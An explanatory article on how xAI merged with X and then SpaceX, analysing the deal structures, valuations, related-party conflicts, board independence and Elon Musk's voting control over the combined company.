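# xAI's Mergers with X and SpaceX: Valuation, Control and Oversight

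## How did xAI, X and SpaceX become one company, and who ran it at each stage?

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company and the maker of Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it. Elon Musk founded it in 2023. It now belongs to SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, and it in turn owns X, the social network formerly called Twitter. Two mergers ten months apart produced this arrangement. On 28 March 2025 xAI and X came under a new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp. (the X merger). On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired that parent (the SpaceX merger), and four months later SpaceX sold shares to the public. Musk already held a majority of the votes in all the companies, so neither deal handed control to anyone new. The deals did change whose money stood behind xAI. And within about a year of the first one, all eleven of the researchers who had founded xAI with Musk were gone.

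### The companies before the mergers

SpaceX (Space Exploration Technologies Corp.) was founded in March 2002. It launches Falcon rockets and Dragon spacecraft, is developing a larger reusable rocket called Starship, and sells internet access through its Starlink satellites. Much of the public information about the two mergers comes from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a version of the disclosure document that a company must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it offers shares to the public. Before SpaceX prepared to list, reporters relied on state company registers and unnamed sources for details of the deals.

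Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 for $44 billion, partly with bank loans, and in 2023 merged it into X Corp., a Nevada company under a holding company called X Holdings Corp. Linda Yaccarino became chief executive in June 2023, and Musk became executive chairman and chief technology officer. In a filing with the California Secretary of State, X Corp. listed Yaccarino as chief executive and Musk as secretary and chief financial officer. Mahmoud Reza Banki joined in November 2024 as the first finance chief X had publicly announced.

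xAI began as X.AI Corp., which Musk registered in Nevada on 9 March 2023, a date that the state's business portal confirms in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023). Musk was the sole director and Jared Birchall the secretary, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. Musk announced the company that July. Igor Babuschkin, formerly of Google DeepMind, led the eleven founding researchers as chief engineer. Grok appeared in November 2023, inside X, for subscribers to its most expensive tier. The two companies were therefore entangled almost from the start, with separate shareholders and one man in charge of both.

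### The X merger, March 2025

Musk announced the first deal on a Friday in a post on X, describing it as a purchase of X by xAI. But according to the notes to SpaceX's accounts, a new parent company, X.AI Holdings Corp., acquired both X Holdings Corp. and X.AI Corp. on the same day through a share exchange. Shareholders of each company exchanged their shares for shares in the new parent, and the two companies became its subsidiaries. TaxProf Blog's *What the xAI Acquisition Means for a SpaceX IPO* (2026) had already inferred this structure from Nevada filings and press reports.

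xAI bought X in an all-stock merger, paying with its own shares instead of cash. Musk could therefore set the terms without raising any money. In a post quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Startup Swallows Up X Social Network in Surprise Deal* (2025), he valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion after debt. Sullivan & Cromwell's *xAI and X Merge in a $113 Billion Transaction* (2025) lists Musk, xAI and X together as the law firm's clients. In a sale between unrelated parties, each side would normally hire its own counsel.

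Musk said he merged the two companies because their futures were intertwined and the merger would combine their data, models, computing power and distribution. X had a constant stream of posts, useful for training models and answering questions about current events, and hundreds of millions of users who might try Grok. xAI had the models and the chips. Combining these made sense, but it is less clear why that required a merger. Grok had already run inside X for more than a year, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's XAI Deal Offers an Unexpected Win for X Investors* (2025) pointed out that the two businesses had worked closely together since 2023, including on data.

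The merger's financial effect would have been harder to achieve another way. X carried $12 billion of debt, and the backers of Musk's Twitter purchase held shares in a social network. The merger exchanged those for shares in an AI company when AI was attracting heavy investment. Bloomberg called this an unexpected win for them in its headline.

On 9 July 2025, a little over three months after the merger, Yaccarino announced that she would step down from X. She was the only chief executive in the group other than Musk.

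X.AI Holdings had only one director when it signed its merger contract with SpaceX on 31 January 2026. SpaceX's *Agreement and Plan of Merger and Reorganization* (2026) refers to "the sole director of xAI" and defines that person as the company's board. Until SpaceX published the contract, outsiders could only guess who else sat on the board. The clause doesn't name the director, but Musk is the most likely candidate, since he signed the contract as president of X.AI Holdings and had been the sole director of X.AI Corp. when it was formed.

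### The SpaceX merger, February 2026

Musk's other companies had begun funding xAI before the second merger. According to TaxProf Blog, SpaceX committed $2 billion in July 2025, and Tesla invested or committed the same amount in January 2026. On 21 January, two entities named K2 Merger Sub Inc. and K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC appeared on the Nevada register, one of them listing SpaceX and its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, as managing members. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Likely to Merge with Elon Musk's Tesla or xAI* reported the registrations while both companies were still declining to comment. The parties signed the merger agreement on 31 January and closed the deal on 2 February.

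The K2 companies existed to carry out a two-step merger, which SpaceX and X.AI Holdings set out in their contract as follows.

1. K2 Merger Sub Inc. merged into X.AI Holdings Corp. and disappeared. X.AI Holdings survived as a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, and its shareholders' stock turned into a right to receive SpaceX stock.
2. Immediately afterwards, X.AI Holdings Corp. merged into K2 Merger Sub 2 LLC. This time the corporation disappeared, and the surviving company took the name X.AI Holdings LLC.

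SpaceX already owned all of xAI after the first merger, and the second was for tax reasons. With the first merger alone, xAI's shareholders would have avoided immediate tax only if SpaceX paid for at least 80 percent control of xAI in voting stock and xAI kept substantially all of its assets. Cash payments put both conditions at risk, and although the deal was called all-stock, the contract let xAI's employees and other workers, apart from Musk, choose cash for some of their shares. The US tax authority treats two such mergers in sequence as one direct merger, which can include far more cash without triggering immediate tax on the stock, up to 60 percent of the price according to TaxProf Blog. The blog judged in March 2026 that this was the most likely structure, and the parties had in fact cited the relevant tax ruling in their contract.

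The same structure kept xAI's debts away from SpaceX. X had brought $12 billion of debt into X.AI Holdings in 2025, and the group had borrowed at least $5 billion more since. Lenders often have the right to demand repayment if a borrower changes hands. In Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), people familiar with the deal said that the two-step form avoided triggering such terms, so nobody had to repay bondholders at closing. The precaution may have been unnecessary. Matt Woodruff, an analyst at the research firm CreditSights, told Reuters that the debt contracts made an exception for Musk and his affiliates, and that SpaceX would presumably count as one.

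Reuters reported that keeping xAI as a separate subsidiary also protects SpaceX from any legal liability arising at xAI. At the time, European authorities were investigating X over accusations that Grok had spread sexualized fake images of real women and children. Gary Simon, a corporate lawyer at Hughes Hubbard & Reed, was more cautious, telling Reuters that when an acquired company becomes a subsidiary, its earlier liabilities do not necessarily become the parent's. His caution is warranted because a separate subsidiary, though a strong barrier to claims against the parent, does not cover anything that SpaceX itself later does or guarantees.

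It also does not stop SpaceX from choosing to pay xAI's bills, and investors seem to have expected that it would. xAI's five-year bonds traded at 107 cents on the dollar before news of the merger, rose to 111 when Reuters first reported the talks, and stood at 113.5 two days after the closing. Bondholders had no new legal claim on SpaceX, so they presumably paid more because they thought a much richer owner would not let xAI default.

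Musk gave a grander reason for the deal in a statement on SpaceX's website, quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk confirms SpaceX has acquired xAI* (2026). He wrote of building the "most ambitious, vertically-integrated innovation engine on (and off) Earth". The main project was data centers in orbit. SpaceX's rockets would launch solar-powered satellites that carried AI chips and shed their heat into space. SpaceX later told investors that it expected to start deploying them as early as 2028.

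Reporters saw a more pressing motive in xAI's need for cash. X.AI Holdings was heavily in debt and earned little compared with SpaceX, and much of what it earned came from Musk's other businesses. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described the merger as a financial lifeline. TaxProf Blog put xAI's cash needs at as much as $1 billion a month and noted widespread speculation that SpaceX's profits would help cover them. Both motives could have played a part, since putting data centers in orbit requires rockets. But xAI could have bought launches from SpaceX under an ordinary contract, and the financing motive fits the timing better because xAI had bills due every month, while the first satellites were at least two years away.

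The contract needed few signatories. Musk signed for X.AI Holdings, and Johnsen signed for SpaceX and both K2 companies. Johnsen worked under Musk, and *Elon Musk's SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) noted that Musk then headed both SpaceX and xAI. The two sides' lawyers were more separate than in 2025. *Gibson Dunn, Sullivan & Cromwell Lead SpaceX, XAI Merger* (Berg, 2026) reported that Gibson Dunn represented SpaceX, while Sullivan & Cromwell again represented xAI.

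Because Musk had a majority of the votes in SpaceX, X.AI Holdings and X, SpaceX's accountants treated both mergers as reorganizations of companies under common control, meaning that the same person already controlled them before they combined. SpaceX therefore restated its past accounts as if the businesses had been together throughout the years shown, and it published no separate accounts for xAI or X.

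### New people in charge

The founding team broke up around the time of the second merger. Later in February 2026, xAI laid off some employees and reorganized its developers into four teams. By about then, half of the co-founders had left. Guodong Zhang, who led the team behind Grok's image and video generator, and Zihang Dai left in early March, while SpaceX and Tesla were auditing the company. Ross Nordeen, the last of Musk's eleven co-founders still at xAI, left before the end of the month.

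The managers who replaced them came from SpaceX. On 10 April Michael Nicolls, a senior vice president who had worked on Starlink, became xAI's president. Anthony Armstrong, xAI's chief financial officer, left in the same shake-up. The top finance job had been unsettled at Musk's companies for some time. At X, it had passed from Musk to Banki within the two and a half years before the first merger.

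In May Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company and that Grok and X would become SpaceX's AI division. This was a reasonably accurate description of how the businesses were managed, but xAI remained legally separate. SpaceX's registration statement of 3 June still defined xAI as X.AI Holdings LLC and its subsidiaries. There was good reason to preserve this separation, because it keeps xAI's liabilities apart from SpaceX's.

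### The listing, Cursor and two new names

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026, in the largest initial public offering to date. It had planned to sell about 556 million shares at an expected price of $135 each, for a total of $75 billion, and to list them on Nasdaq and its Texas exchange under the symbol SPCX. The offering valued the whole company at about $1.77 trillion. Musk was chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board at the time of the listing. Public investors could now own part of xAI, but only by buying shares in SpaceX as a whole, including its rocket and satellite businesses.

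Four days later SpaceX agreed to use its newly listed stock to buy another AI business, Anysphere, which makes Cursor, a program that helps people write software with AI. In April SpaceX had obtained the right either to buy Anysphere for $60 billion later in the year or to pay $10 billion for their joint work. Under the merger agreement that SpaceX (2026) disclosed on 16 June, a SpaceX subsidiary would merge into Anysphere and Anysphere would survive, much as in the first step of the xAI deal. Anysphere's shareholders received SpaceX stock when the purchase closed on 14 August, and its staff joined xAI. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's founders, is now xAI's chief product officer.

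xAI also changed its name twice. In July 2026 it became SpaceXAI. On 4 October Musk posted that it would change again, after President Donald Trump had pushed for the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as described in Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). By late October the company's terms of service carried the full new name, SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, a Nevada company based in Austin, Texas.

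## How were the two mergers priced, and who gained or bore the cost?

Musk paid for both companies in shares, so what each side's investors received depended on the exchange ratio, the number of the buyer's shares given for each share of the company bought. That ratio depends only on the relative value of the two companies. If Musk had doubled both valuations in either merger, every investor would still have owned the same fraction of the combined company.

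X's investors gained most clearly, because they went from owning part of an indebted social network to owning stock in a much more valuable listed company. SpaceX's shareholders gave up about a fifth of their company for a business with heavy losses. It is harder to say whether this left them worse off, because the stock market has since valued the combined company well above the merger price.

### The price of X

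In March 2025, Musk valued X's shares at $33 billion, which was $45 billion for the whole business less its debt. With xAI at $80 billion, the new parent, X.AI Holdings Corp., was worth $113 billion, and X's holders were entitled to about 29 percent of it. SpaceX later disclosed that each X share became 2.776 shares in the parent and each X.AI Corp. share became one.

The $45 billion was just above the $44 billion Musk paid for Twitter in 2022. Mercer Capital's *All in the Family* (2026) describes that purchase as overpriced and puts the debt used to fund it at $13 billion. Musk and his co-investors had therefore supplied about $31 billion, and the merger put them slightly ahead on paper.

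By August 2024 the fund manager Fidelity, one of the co-investors, had cut the value of its stake in X by almost 80 percent. The same cut to all of X's equity would have left about $7 billion, enough for roughly 8 percent of the new parent. That was one fund's estimate, and it was seven months old at the time of the merger, so it is better treated as a low estimate than as the right price.

xAI's valuation had risen as well. A funding round in late 2024 had put it at about $50 billion, and at that figure X's holders would have received 40 percent of the parent. But X also owned 250 million of xAI's preferred shares. Even at the $21.65 that investors had paid per share in the 2024 round, these were worth $5.4 billion, about a sixth of X's equity value. So part of what xAI bought was its own stock.

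Later in 2025, investors put money into the combined company at $36.56 a share, slightly more than the roughly $35 implied by Musk's $80 billion valuation. This gives his valuation some support, though SpaceX itself bought nearly a third of those shares.

X's employees also benefited. In 2023 X gave them share awards that would pay out only if the company was sold or listed. X dropped that condition in 2025, at an accounting cost of $588 million.

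### The price of xAI

Ten months after the X merger, SpaceX was valued at $1 trillion and xAI, which now included X, at $250 billion, according to people familiar with the deal quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). Philyaw and Curriden (2026), in *Dallas Dealmaker Co-Leads Earth-Shattering $1.25T SpaceX Merger*, described the total as an enterprise valuation, a measure that normally includes debt. The exchange ratio came from the prices of single shares:

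$75.46 per xAI share ÷ $526.59 per SpaceX share = 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share

SpaceX confirmed the first price in its registration statement, which lists $75.46 as the cash that eligible xAI workers could take in place of stock. The second price can be calculated from the first and the ratio. SpaceX split each of its shares into five in May 2026, so the merger price is equivalent to about $105.32 per share today.

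Tesla's $2 billion investment of January 2026 shows how this worked in practice.

1. At $75.46 a share, $2 billion bought 26,504,108 xAI shares.
2. Multiplying by 0.1433 and rounding up gives 3,798,039 SpaceX shares.
3. The five-for-one split turned these into 18,990,195 shares, exactly the holding that SpaceX disclosed.
4. At the June offering price of $135, they were worth about $2.56 billion, a gain of 28 percent in about five months.

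For an investor who had held X since before the first merger, each X share became 2.776 xAI shares and then, after the split, almost two SpaceX shares, worth about $268 at the offering price.

The price of $75.46 per xAI share had some basis outside the merger, because investors had paid the same in xAI's last funding round, which had raised $13.5 billion by the end of 2025. But those investors were buying small stakes, and one investor was Tesla, which Musk also runs. They also received preferred shares, whose holders get their money back before ordinary shareholders if a company is wound up. SpaceX paid the same price for xAI's ordinary shares, which lacked that protection. The price had also doubled since the round earlier in 2025.

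SpaceX's price had also gone up. The value SpaceX gave for employees' stock options at the end of 2025 implies a share price of about $85 in post-split terms, compared with $105 in the merger a month later. At $85, the exchange ratio would have been about 0.18, and xAI's holders would have received nearly a quarter more SpaceX stock. SpaceX's higher price therefore offset part of the cost to its shareholders of the rise in xAI's price.

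### Musk on both sides

Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller in each merger, so no independent buyer tested either price. An unrelated buyer would have had an incentive to push xAI's price down. Because Musk held large stakes in both SpaceX and xAI, a generous price for xAI would have enriched him at other shareholders' expense only if he owned a larger fraction of xAI than of SpaceX.

Musk had one separate incentive tied to xAI's value. In November 2025 he received an award of shares in twelve parts, each worth 1 percent of xAI's valuation when it reached a set milestone. The first milestone was $213 billion, below the $250 billion at which the SpaceX merger valued xAI. The award also required xAI to raise at least $2 billion from investors at the time and Musk to stay in his job. SpaceX terminated the award in March 2026.

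Companies have standard ways of handling such conflicts. A committee of independent directors can negotiate the price, an outside firm can give a fairness opinion (a written view on whether the price is fair to shareholders), and the shareholders other than the controlling owner can hold their own vote. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on the liability of directors and officers, cited the columnist Matt Levine's view that a merger of two public Musk companies would ordinarily involve a committee, a fairness opinion, a shareholder vote and probably a lawsuit. Because SpaceX and xAI were private, Musk could set their relative values, close the deal and then inform investors.

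No fairness opinion, independent committee or separate minority vote is publicly known for either merger. xAI could hardly have formed an independent committee in 2026, since X.AI Holdings had only one director. SpaceX director Antonio Gracias seems to have had interests on both sides. His investment firm, Valor, holds SpaceX stock through several entities, including one called VSV II XAI Holdings. SpaceX did not plan to adopt a written policy for reviewing related-party transactions (deals with its insiders and their businesses) until it went public. The law firm on xAI's side had handled a series of deals for Musk's companies since 2024, according to Bloomberg's *Sullivan & Cromwell, Gibson Dunn Guide Musk’s SpaceX, xAI Merger* (2026).

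The accounting makes it harder to check the prices afterwards. A company that buys an unrelated business normally records what it bought at current value, and anything it paid above that as goodwill. If the business later disappoints, the company may have to write that goodwill down, and shareholders can then see that it overpaid. Under the common-control treatment, SpaceX instead carried over the historical book values of xAI and X and recorded no new goodwill, so it has none from either merger to write down. The whole group's assets had a book value of $92 billion at the end of 2025, far less than the $250 billion at which the SpaceX merger valued xAI alone.

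SOC Investment Group, an adviser to union-affiliated pension funds, objected to SpaceX's disclosures about xAI. It argued that the departure of xAI's co-founders should have prompted SpaceX to analyze the value of xAI's assets, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Paperwork Draws Disclosure Scrutiny* (2026). The complaint was reasonable, since those researchers were part of what SpaceX had paid for. However, SOC owned no SpaceX stock, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions*.

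No shareholder appears to have sued over the price of either merger. Tesla's shareholders did sue over a similar deal, Tesla's $2.6 billion purchase of the solar company SolarCity in 2016. They called it a bailout of SolarCity, which Musk chaired and which had $1.5 billion of debt. The litigation ended in Musk's favor after seven years, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. The Delaware court applied its "entire fairness" standard, which examines both the price and how the parties reached it. The case shows that a deal can survive close review despite a conflict of interest. The xAI mergers have had no such review, and SpaceX's new rules as a public company make shareholder lawsuits more difficult.

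Tesla and SpaceX are handling their possible merger very differently from the two xAI mergers. Each company has a committee examining the idea, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026). Any deal would also need the support of more than half of Tesla's outstanding shares, and the companies had not settled terms by early December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

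### What SpaceX's shareholders got for a fifth of the company

SpaceX's AI segment consists mainly of Grok, X and xAI's data centers, which SpaceX acquired in the merger. The segment's restated 2025 results show how much it cost to run. The investor Tomasz Tunguz took the segment figures below from SpaceX's registration statement.

| 2025, in billions of dollars (rounded) | AI | Starlink | Space | Whole company |
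|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.2 | 11.4 | 4.1 | 18.7 |
| Operating profit or loss | −6.4 | +4.4 | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Capital spending | 12.7 | 4.2 | 3.8 | 20.7 |

xAI made up 20 percent of the merger's total valuation. The AI segment brought in 17 percent of 2025 revenue, so on sales alone the price was not wildly out of line. The merger valued xAI at about 78 times its revenue and the rest of SpaceX at about 65 times. The difference was in profit and spending. Without the AI segment, SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. The segment also took 61 percent of capital spending, and its operating loss had quadrupled from $1.6 billion in 2024, according to *SpaceX AI Unit Posts $6.4B Loss While Mirroring Meta’s Infrastructure Strategy*.

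Critics say these figures show that the merger rescued xAI and X at the expense of SpaceX's shareholders. Bloomberg Law pointed out that xAI faced well-funded rivals, while SpaceX had few credible competitors. Corporate governance experts cited in The Race to the Bottom's *SpaceX & xAI* compared the deal with Tesla's purchase of SolarCity. xAI's borrowing costs support the critics. The merger left SpaceX's shareholders funding a business that was paying 12.5 percent interest on about $3 billion of secured notes due in 2030, a rate that lenders usually demand only when they see a serious risk of default.

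Defenders can answer that the merger gave investors a way to sell their shares and a stake in a fast-growing AI business. The ability to sell mostly benefited xAI and X shareholders, because SpaceX could have gone public without the merger. The argument about the AI stake has become more persuasive since the merger.

Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*, reported that SpaceX made $4.4 billion in net income on revenue of $14.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. AI revenue was $7.56 billion, nearly three times the previous quarter's figure and well above the $5.25 billion from Starlink and related services. The AI segment lost $1.26 billion from operations in the second quarter (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but it had probably stopped losing money by the third. Starlink and related services earned $2.37 billion of SpaceX's $2.79 billion third-quarter operating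 profit, which leaves about $0.4 billion for AI and Space together, and Space had lost $542 million the quarter before.

These results are only partly a return on what SpaceX bought in February. The AI revenue comes mainly from renting data-center capacity to other AI developers, including Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, a Reuters report published by KSL. xAI's own models have contributed much less. The quarter also included about six weeks of revenue from Anysphere, which SpaceX bought separately. SpaceX has spent heavily since the merger, with capital spending of $19.6 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as the whole group spent in 2025. Analysts cited by Gerut expect capital spending of about $70 billion for the full year and $197.4 billion in 2028, and expect SpaceX's debt to reach $350 billion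 in 2029. SpaceX's shareholders will carry much of the risk that demand for data-center capacity falls short.

The stock market has so far been favorable. SpaceX's shares closed their first day at about $161, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX value surges past $2 trillion in historic IPO debut* (2026). Its value passed $2.5 trillion on the next trading day, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX surges 20% in first full day of trading* (2026). The price later fell. In October Musk said he would offer one share to every child in America, and Gerut put the cost at about $10.5 billion for 72 million children, or roughly $146 a share. At that price, which was 39 percent above the merger price of $105.32 a share, the 13.1 billion shares expected after the offering were worth about $1.9 trillion, excluding those issued for Anysphere.

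That gain does not show that the merger benefited SpaceX's original shareholders, who might have done as well or better without it. They gave up a fifth of the company, so they gained only if xAI added more than a quarter to what SpaceX would have been worth alone. With the combined company at $1.9 trillion, the merger cost them money if SpaceX without xAI would now be worth more than about $1.5 trillion. There is no market price for SpaceX without xAI. The AI segment's recent growth makes the purchase look better than it did in February, but investors also value SpaceX for Starlink and its rockets.

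Early investors had agreed to hold their shares for a time after the listing. According to Fortune (2026), the first of these restrictions were due to lift after SpaceX's second-quarter results in August, and about 900 million more shares, more than SpaceX had sold in the offering, were to become free for sale after the third-quarter results. Musk cannot sell his shares until 2027.

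## How does Musk control the combined company, and what can anyone else do?

Musk controlled all three companies before the mergers, and he now has about 82 percent of the votes in SpaceX and a little under half of its shares. He can choose and remove every director, and nobody can dismiss him as chief executive without his consent. Other shareholders can sell their stock, and large holders can make proposals or sue, but they cannot outvote him. Tesla's other shareholders have more influence because Musk owns only about a fifth of that company's shares. SpaceX and Tesla discussed a merger in the autumn of 2026 but ended the talks on 7 December because they could not agree on a price.

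### The vote count

SpaceX has two classes of voting stock. A Class A share, the kind the public can buy, carries one vote, and a Class B share carries ten. In its June registration statement, SpaceX (2026) calculated that Musk would have 82.4 percent of the votes after the offering, based on the number of shares at the end of March plus those sold in the offering.

| Millions | Class A shares | Class B shares | Votes |
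|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 849 | 5,219 | 53,040 |
| Everyone else | 6,531 | 477 | 11,297 |
| Total | 7,380 | 5,696 | 64,337 |

Musk's 6.068 billion shares are about 46 percent of the total. They include 1.302 billion Class B shares from two pay awards, which he can already vote but will not fully own until SpaceX meets certain goals. Without them, he would have about 78 percent of the votes.

SpaceX's table of large shareholders gives Musk 84.4 percent of the votes, based on a share count from 1 May and including 350 million Class B shares that he could buy by exercising stock options. Musk's most recent disclosure, from August, puts his stake at 48.4 percent and his share of the votes at more than 82 percent, according to trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026). The stake looks larger than in June mainly because it also counts the options. SpaceX's purchase of Anysphere that month had little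 effect on his control. The Motley Fool's *A New SEC Filing Reveals Exactly How Many Shares of SpaceX* (2026) estimated that it would reduce his share of the votes by less than one percentage point.

Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them, and SpaceX can issue new ones only to Musk, his family and certain related entities. As other early investors sell their Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, the extra votes disappear and Musk's percentage of the votes rises. His own sales would lower it, but slowly. Based on the June numbers, he could keep a majority of the votes with about 12 percent of the company's shares if they were all Class B. Class B shares also keep their extra votes when transferred to family members or trusts, so this control could outlast him.

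### Awards that carry votes before they pay out

SpaceX's board granted Musk the larger award, 1 billion Class B shares, on 13 January 2026. It has 15 parts, each tied to a market value between $500 billion and $7.5 trillion. SpaceX has already passed the first few of these values, but none of the shares vest until there is also a permanent human colony on Mars with at least one million inhabitants.

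The other award, of 302 million Class B shares, has 12 parts tied to market values from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. It also requires SpaceX to complete data centers beyond Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. For comparison, the world's power stations generate an average of 3 to 4 terawatts. Both awards require Musk to stay in his job.

Musk can already vote these shares, although the goals are so remote that he may never own them. The second award replaced his earlier xAI award, which would have given him Class A shares only as he met each milestone. He had already earned 25 million of those shares when SpaceX canceled the whole award and gave him roughly the same total number of Class B shares. This raised his votes from the award from 25 million to about 3 billion. But the 25 million shares he gave up would have been worth about $3.4 billion at the offering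 price, and the new condition is much harder to meet.

### The board

Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51 percent of SpaceX's directors, rounded up, or five on a board of eight. Musk holds about 92 percent of the Class B shares, so he chooses all five. All shareholders together elect the other three, and his majority of the overall vote decides those seats too. He can remove any director in writing, without giving a reason or calling a meeting.

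Only holders of a majority of the Class B votes can remove Musk as a director, chairman or chief executive. The other Class B holders have 477 million shares between them, while his unvested awards contain 1,302 million. Even if he sold all his other shares, he could stay in his job by voting the award shares, which he keeps as long as he has the job.

SpaceX named these directors before the listing.

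| Director | Who elects the seat | Independent, according to SpaceX | Ties to Musk or his companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | Class B | No | Chief executive of SpaceX and Tesla |
| Gwynne Shotwell | Class B | No | SpaceX's president since 2008 |
| Antonio Gracias | Class B | No | Runs Valor, which leases equipment to xAI; director of Neuralink and The Boring Company; former director of Tesla and SolarCity |
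| Donald Harrison | Class B | Yes | Executive at Google, a SpaceX investor and customer |
| Luke Nosek | Class B | Yes | Co-founded PayPal with Musk |
| Ira Ehrenpreis | All shareholders | Yes | Director of Tesla |
| Randy Glein | All shareholders | Yes | Co-founded DFJ Growth, a SpaceX investor |
| Steve Jurvetson | All shareholders | Yes | Director of Tesla until 2020 |

Five of the eight directors count as independent, which would satisfy Nasdaq's usual requirement of a majority. But the board made that judgment itself, and a seat on another Musk company's board does not automatically disqualify a director. Ehrenpreis, for example, counts as independent at SpaceX although he serves with Musk on Tesla's board. These ties do not prove that a director would put Musk's interests first. Nosek owns about 33 million SpaceX shares, worth some $4.5 billion at the offering price, so he has a strong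 reason to object to a deal that would hurt the company, but Musk decides whether he stays on the board.

SpaceX is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules because one person has more than half of the votes for directors. It may therefore operate without a majority of independent directors and without fully independent compensation and nominating committees. SpaceX uses the second exemption. Ehrenpreis chairs its compensation and nominating committee, and the other members are Nosek and Gracias, who is not independent. The committee oversees executive pay, including Musk's, and recommends board candidates.

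The exemption does not cover the audit committee, which checks the company's accounts and its auditors. Glein chairs it and Jurvetson is the other member. SpaceX had a year from the listing to find a third. SpaceX planned to set up only one other committee at the listing, and neither committee's listed duties include AI safety.

### The Valor leases

Gracias's investment firm, Valor, supplies computing equipment that an xAI subsidiary leases under three contracts. These commit the subsidiary to lifetime payments of $6,986 million, $6,633 million and $6,587 million. The total, about $20.2 billion, is more than six times the AI segment's 2025 revenue. xAI paid $885 million under these leases in 2025 and another $1,917 million in the first four months of 2026.

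SpaceX or one of its subsidiaries has guaranteed the payments, so xAI's legal separation does not protect SpaceX from having to make them. If xAI could not pay, SpaceX would owe the money to a firm run by one of its own directors.

The leases may still be fair. Renting chips is a common way for a company short of cash to expand, and Valor would lose heavily if SpaceX suffered, because its funds hold 503 million SpaceX shares, worth about $68 billion at the offering price. However, the investors who profit from the leases may not be the ones who own the shares. SpaceX stated that its contracts with Tesla were on terms at least as good as an unrelated company would offer, but it made no such statement when it described the Valor leases.

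Since SpaceX's listing, its policy has required the audit committee to review related-party transactions worth more than $120,000. Committee members may not discuss or vote on deals in which they have a stake, and some arrangements, including executive pay, are approved in advance. xAI signed the Valor leases before this policy existed. Similar contracts in the future will at least go before two directors with no direct role in them, whereas xAI's parent company had only one director in January 2026.

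The committee will probably have plenty of Tesla contracts to review. xAI bought goods and services worth $506 million from Tesla in 2025 and $303 million in the first four months of 2026, mostly large batteries. The committee has little power over another conflict, because SpaceX's charter lets directors take most business opportunities elsewhere unless someone offered them the opportunity solely in their SpaceX role. Musk could therefore develop many AI products at Tesla that xAI might have wanted, and SpaceX would have no claim to them.

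### What other shareholders can do

To put a proposal to a vote, shareholders must have held $1 million of stock or 3 percent of the voting shares for at least six months. They must also ask holders of at least 67 percent of the votes for support. Everyone other than Musk together has less than 18 percent, so they have to ask Musk, who can then vote the proposal down. Shareholders with half of the shares entitled to vote can call a special meeting, but almost every investor apart from Musk would have to join in.

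The usual remedy when a controlling shareholder makes a deal with himself is a derivative suit, which other shareholders bring on the company's behalf against the people running it. SpaceX allows these suits only from investors who hold at least 3 percent of its stock, about 392 million shares, or $53 billion at the offering price. Investors may combine their holdings to reach that level. In SpaceX's ownership table, only Musk and the Valor funds were clearly above it on their own.

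SpaceX's bylaws also control where and how shareholders can sue. Cases must go to the Texas Business Court, a state court for commercial disputes. Shareholders give up the right to a jury and cannot bring a class action or combine their cases unless SpaceX agrees. If another court refuses to transfer a case to Texas, the dispute goes to binding private arbitration in Houston. Arbitration will probably matter most for federal securities fraud, because only federal courts can hear many of those claims. If shareholders bring more than three similar arbitration claims within three years, all but the first must wait until that one is resolved.

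SpaceX argued that these rules would make the application of Texas law more consistent, and it warned investors that courts might refuse to enforce some of them.

A shareholder who reaches court still faces a difficult test. Texas law presumes that the directors of a listed company acted in good faith, on good information and in the company's interest. The shareholder must overcome that presumption and then prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. Showing that Musk was on both sides of a future SpaceX deal, or that the deal was badly overpriced, would not be enough. Shareholders had to prove much less under the fairness standard in the SolarCity case.

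### The case for and against founder control

Many American technology companies, including Meta and Google's parent Alphabet, have two classes of shares. Fortune (2026) summarized the usual arguments in February. Supporters say founders with extra votes can concentrate on long-term plans, while critics say the extra votes make them less accountable. SpaceX defended its own rules by saying they would discourage low or coercive takeover bids and encourage buyers to negotiate with the board, and that this outweighed the risk of losing an attractive offer.

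The long-term argument has some force at SpaceX, whose rockets and orbital data centers need years of spending before they can make money. Impatient shareholders might well cut such projects. This supports letting Musk set the strategy, but it does not explain why it should be so hard for shareholders to sue over a contract with a director's firm or the price paid for another Musk company.

The Motley Fool pointed out in August that investors knew the terms when they bought. But it also argued that the xAI purchase had diluted the value of existing SpaceX holdings and that buying Tesla at a high price could do the same.

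### The talks with Tesla

Investors had been expecting a Tesla deal since before the listing. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that SpaceX had added a sentence to its registration statement saying it might issue "a significant amount of equity" in future deals. Some on Wall Street took this as a hint of a Tesla deal.

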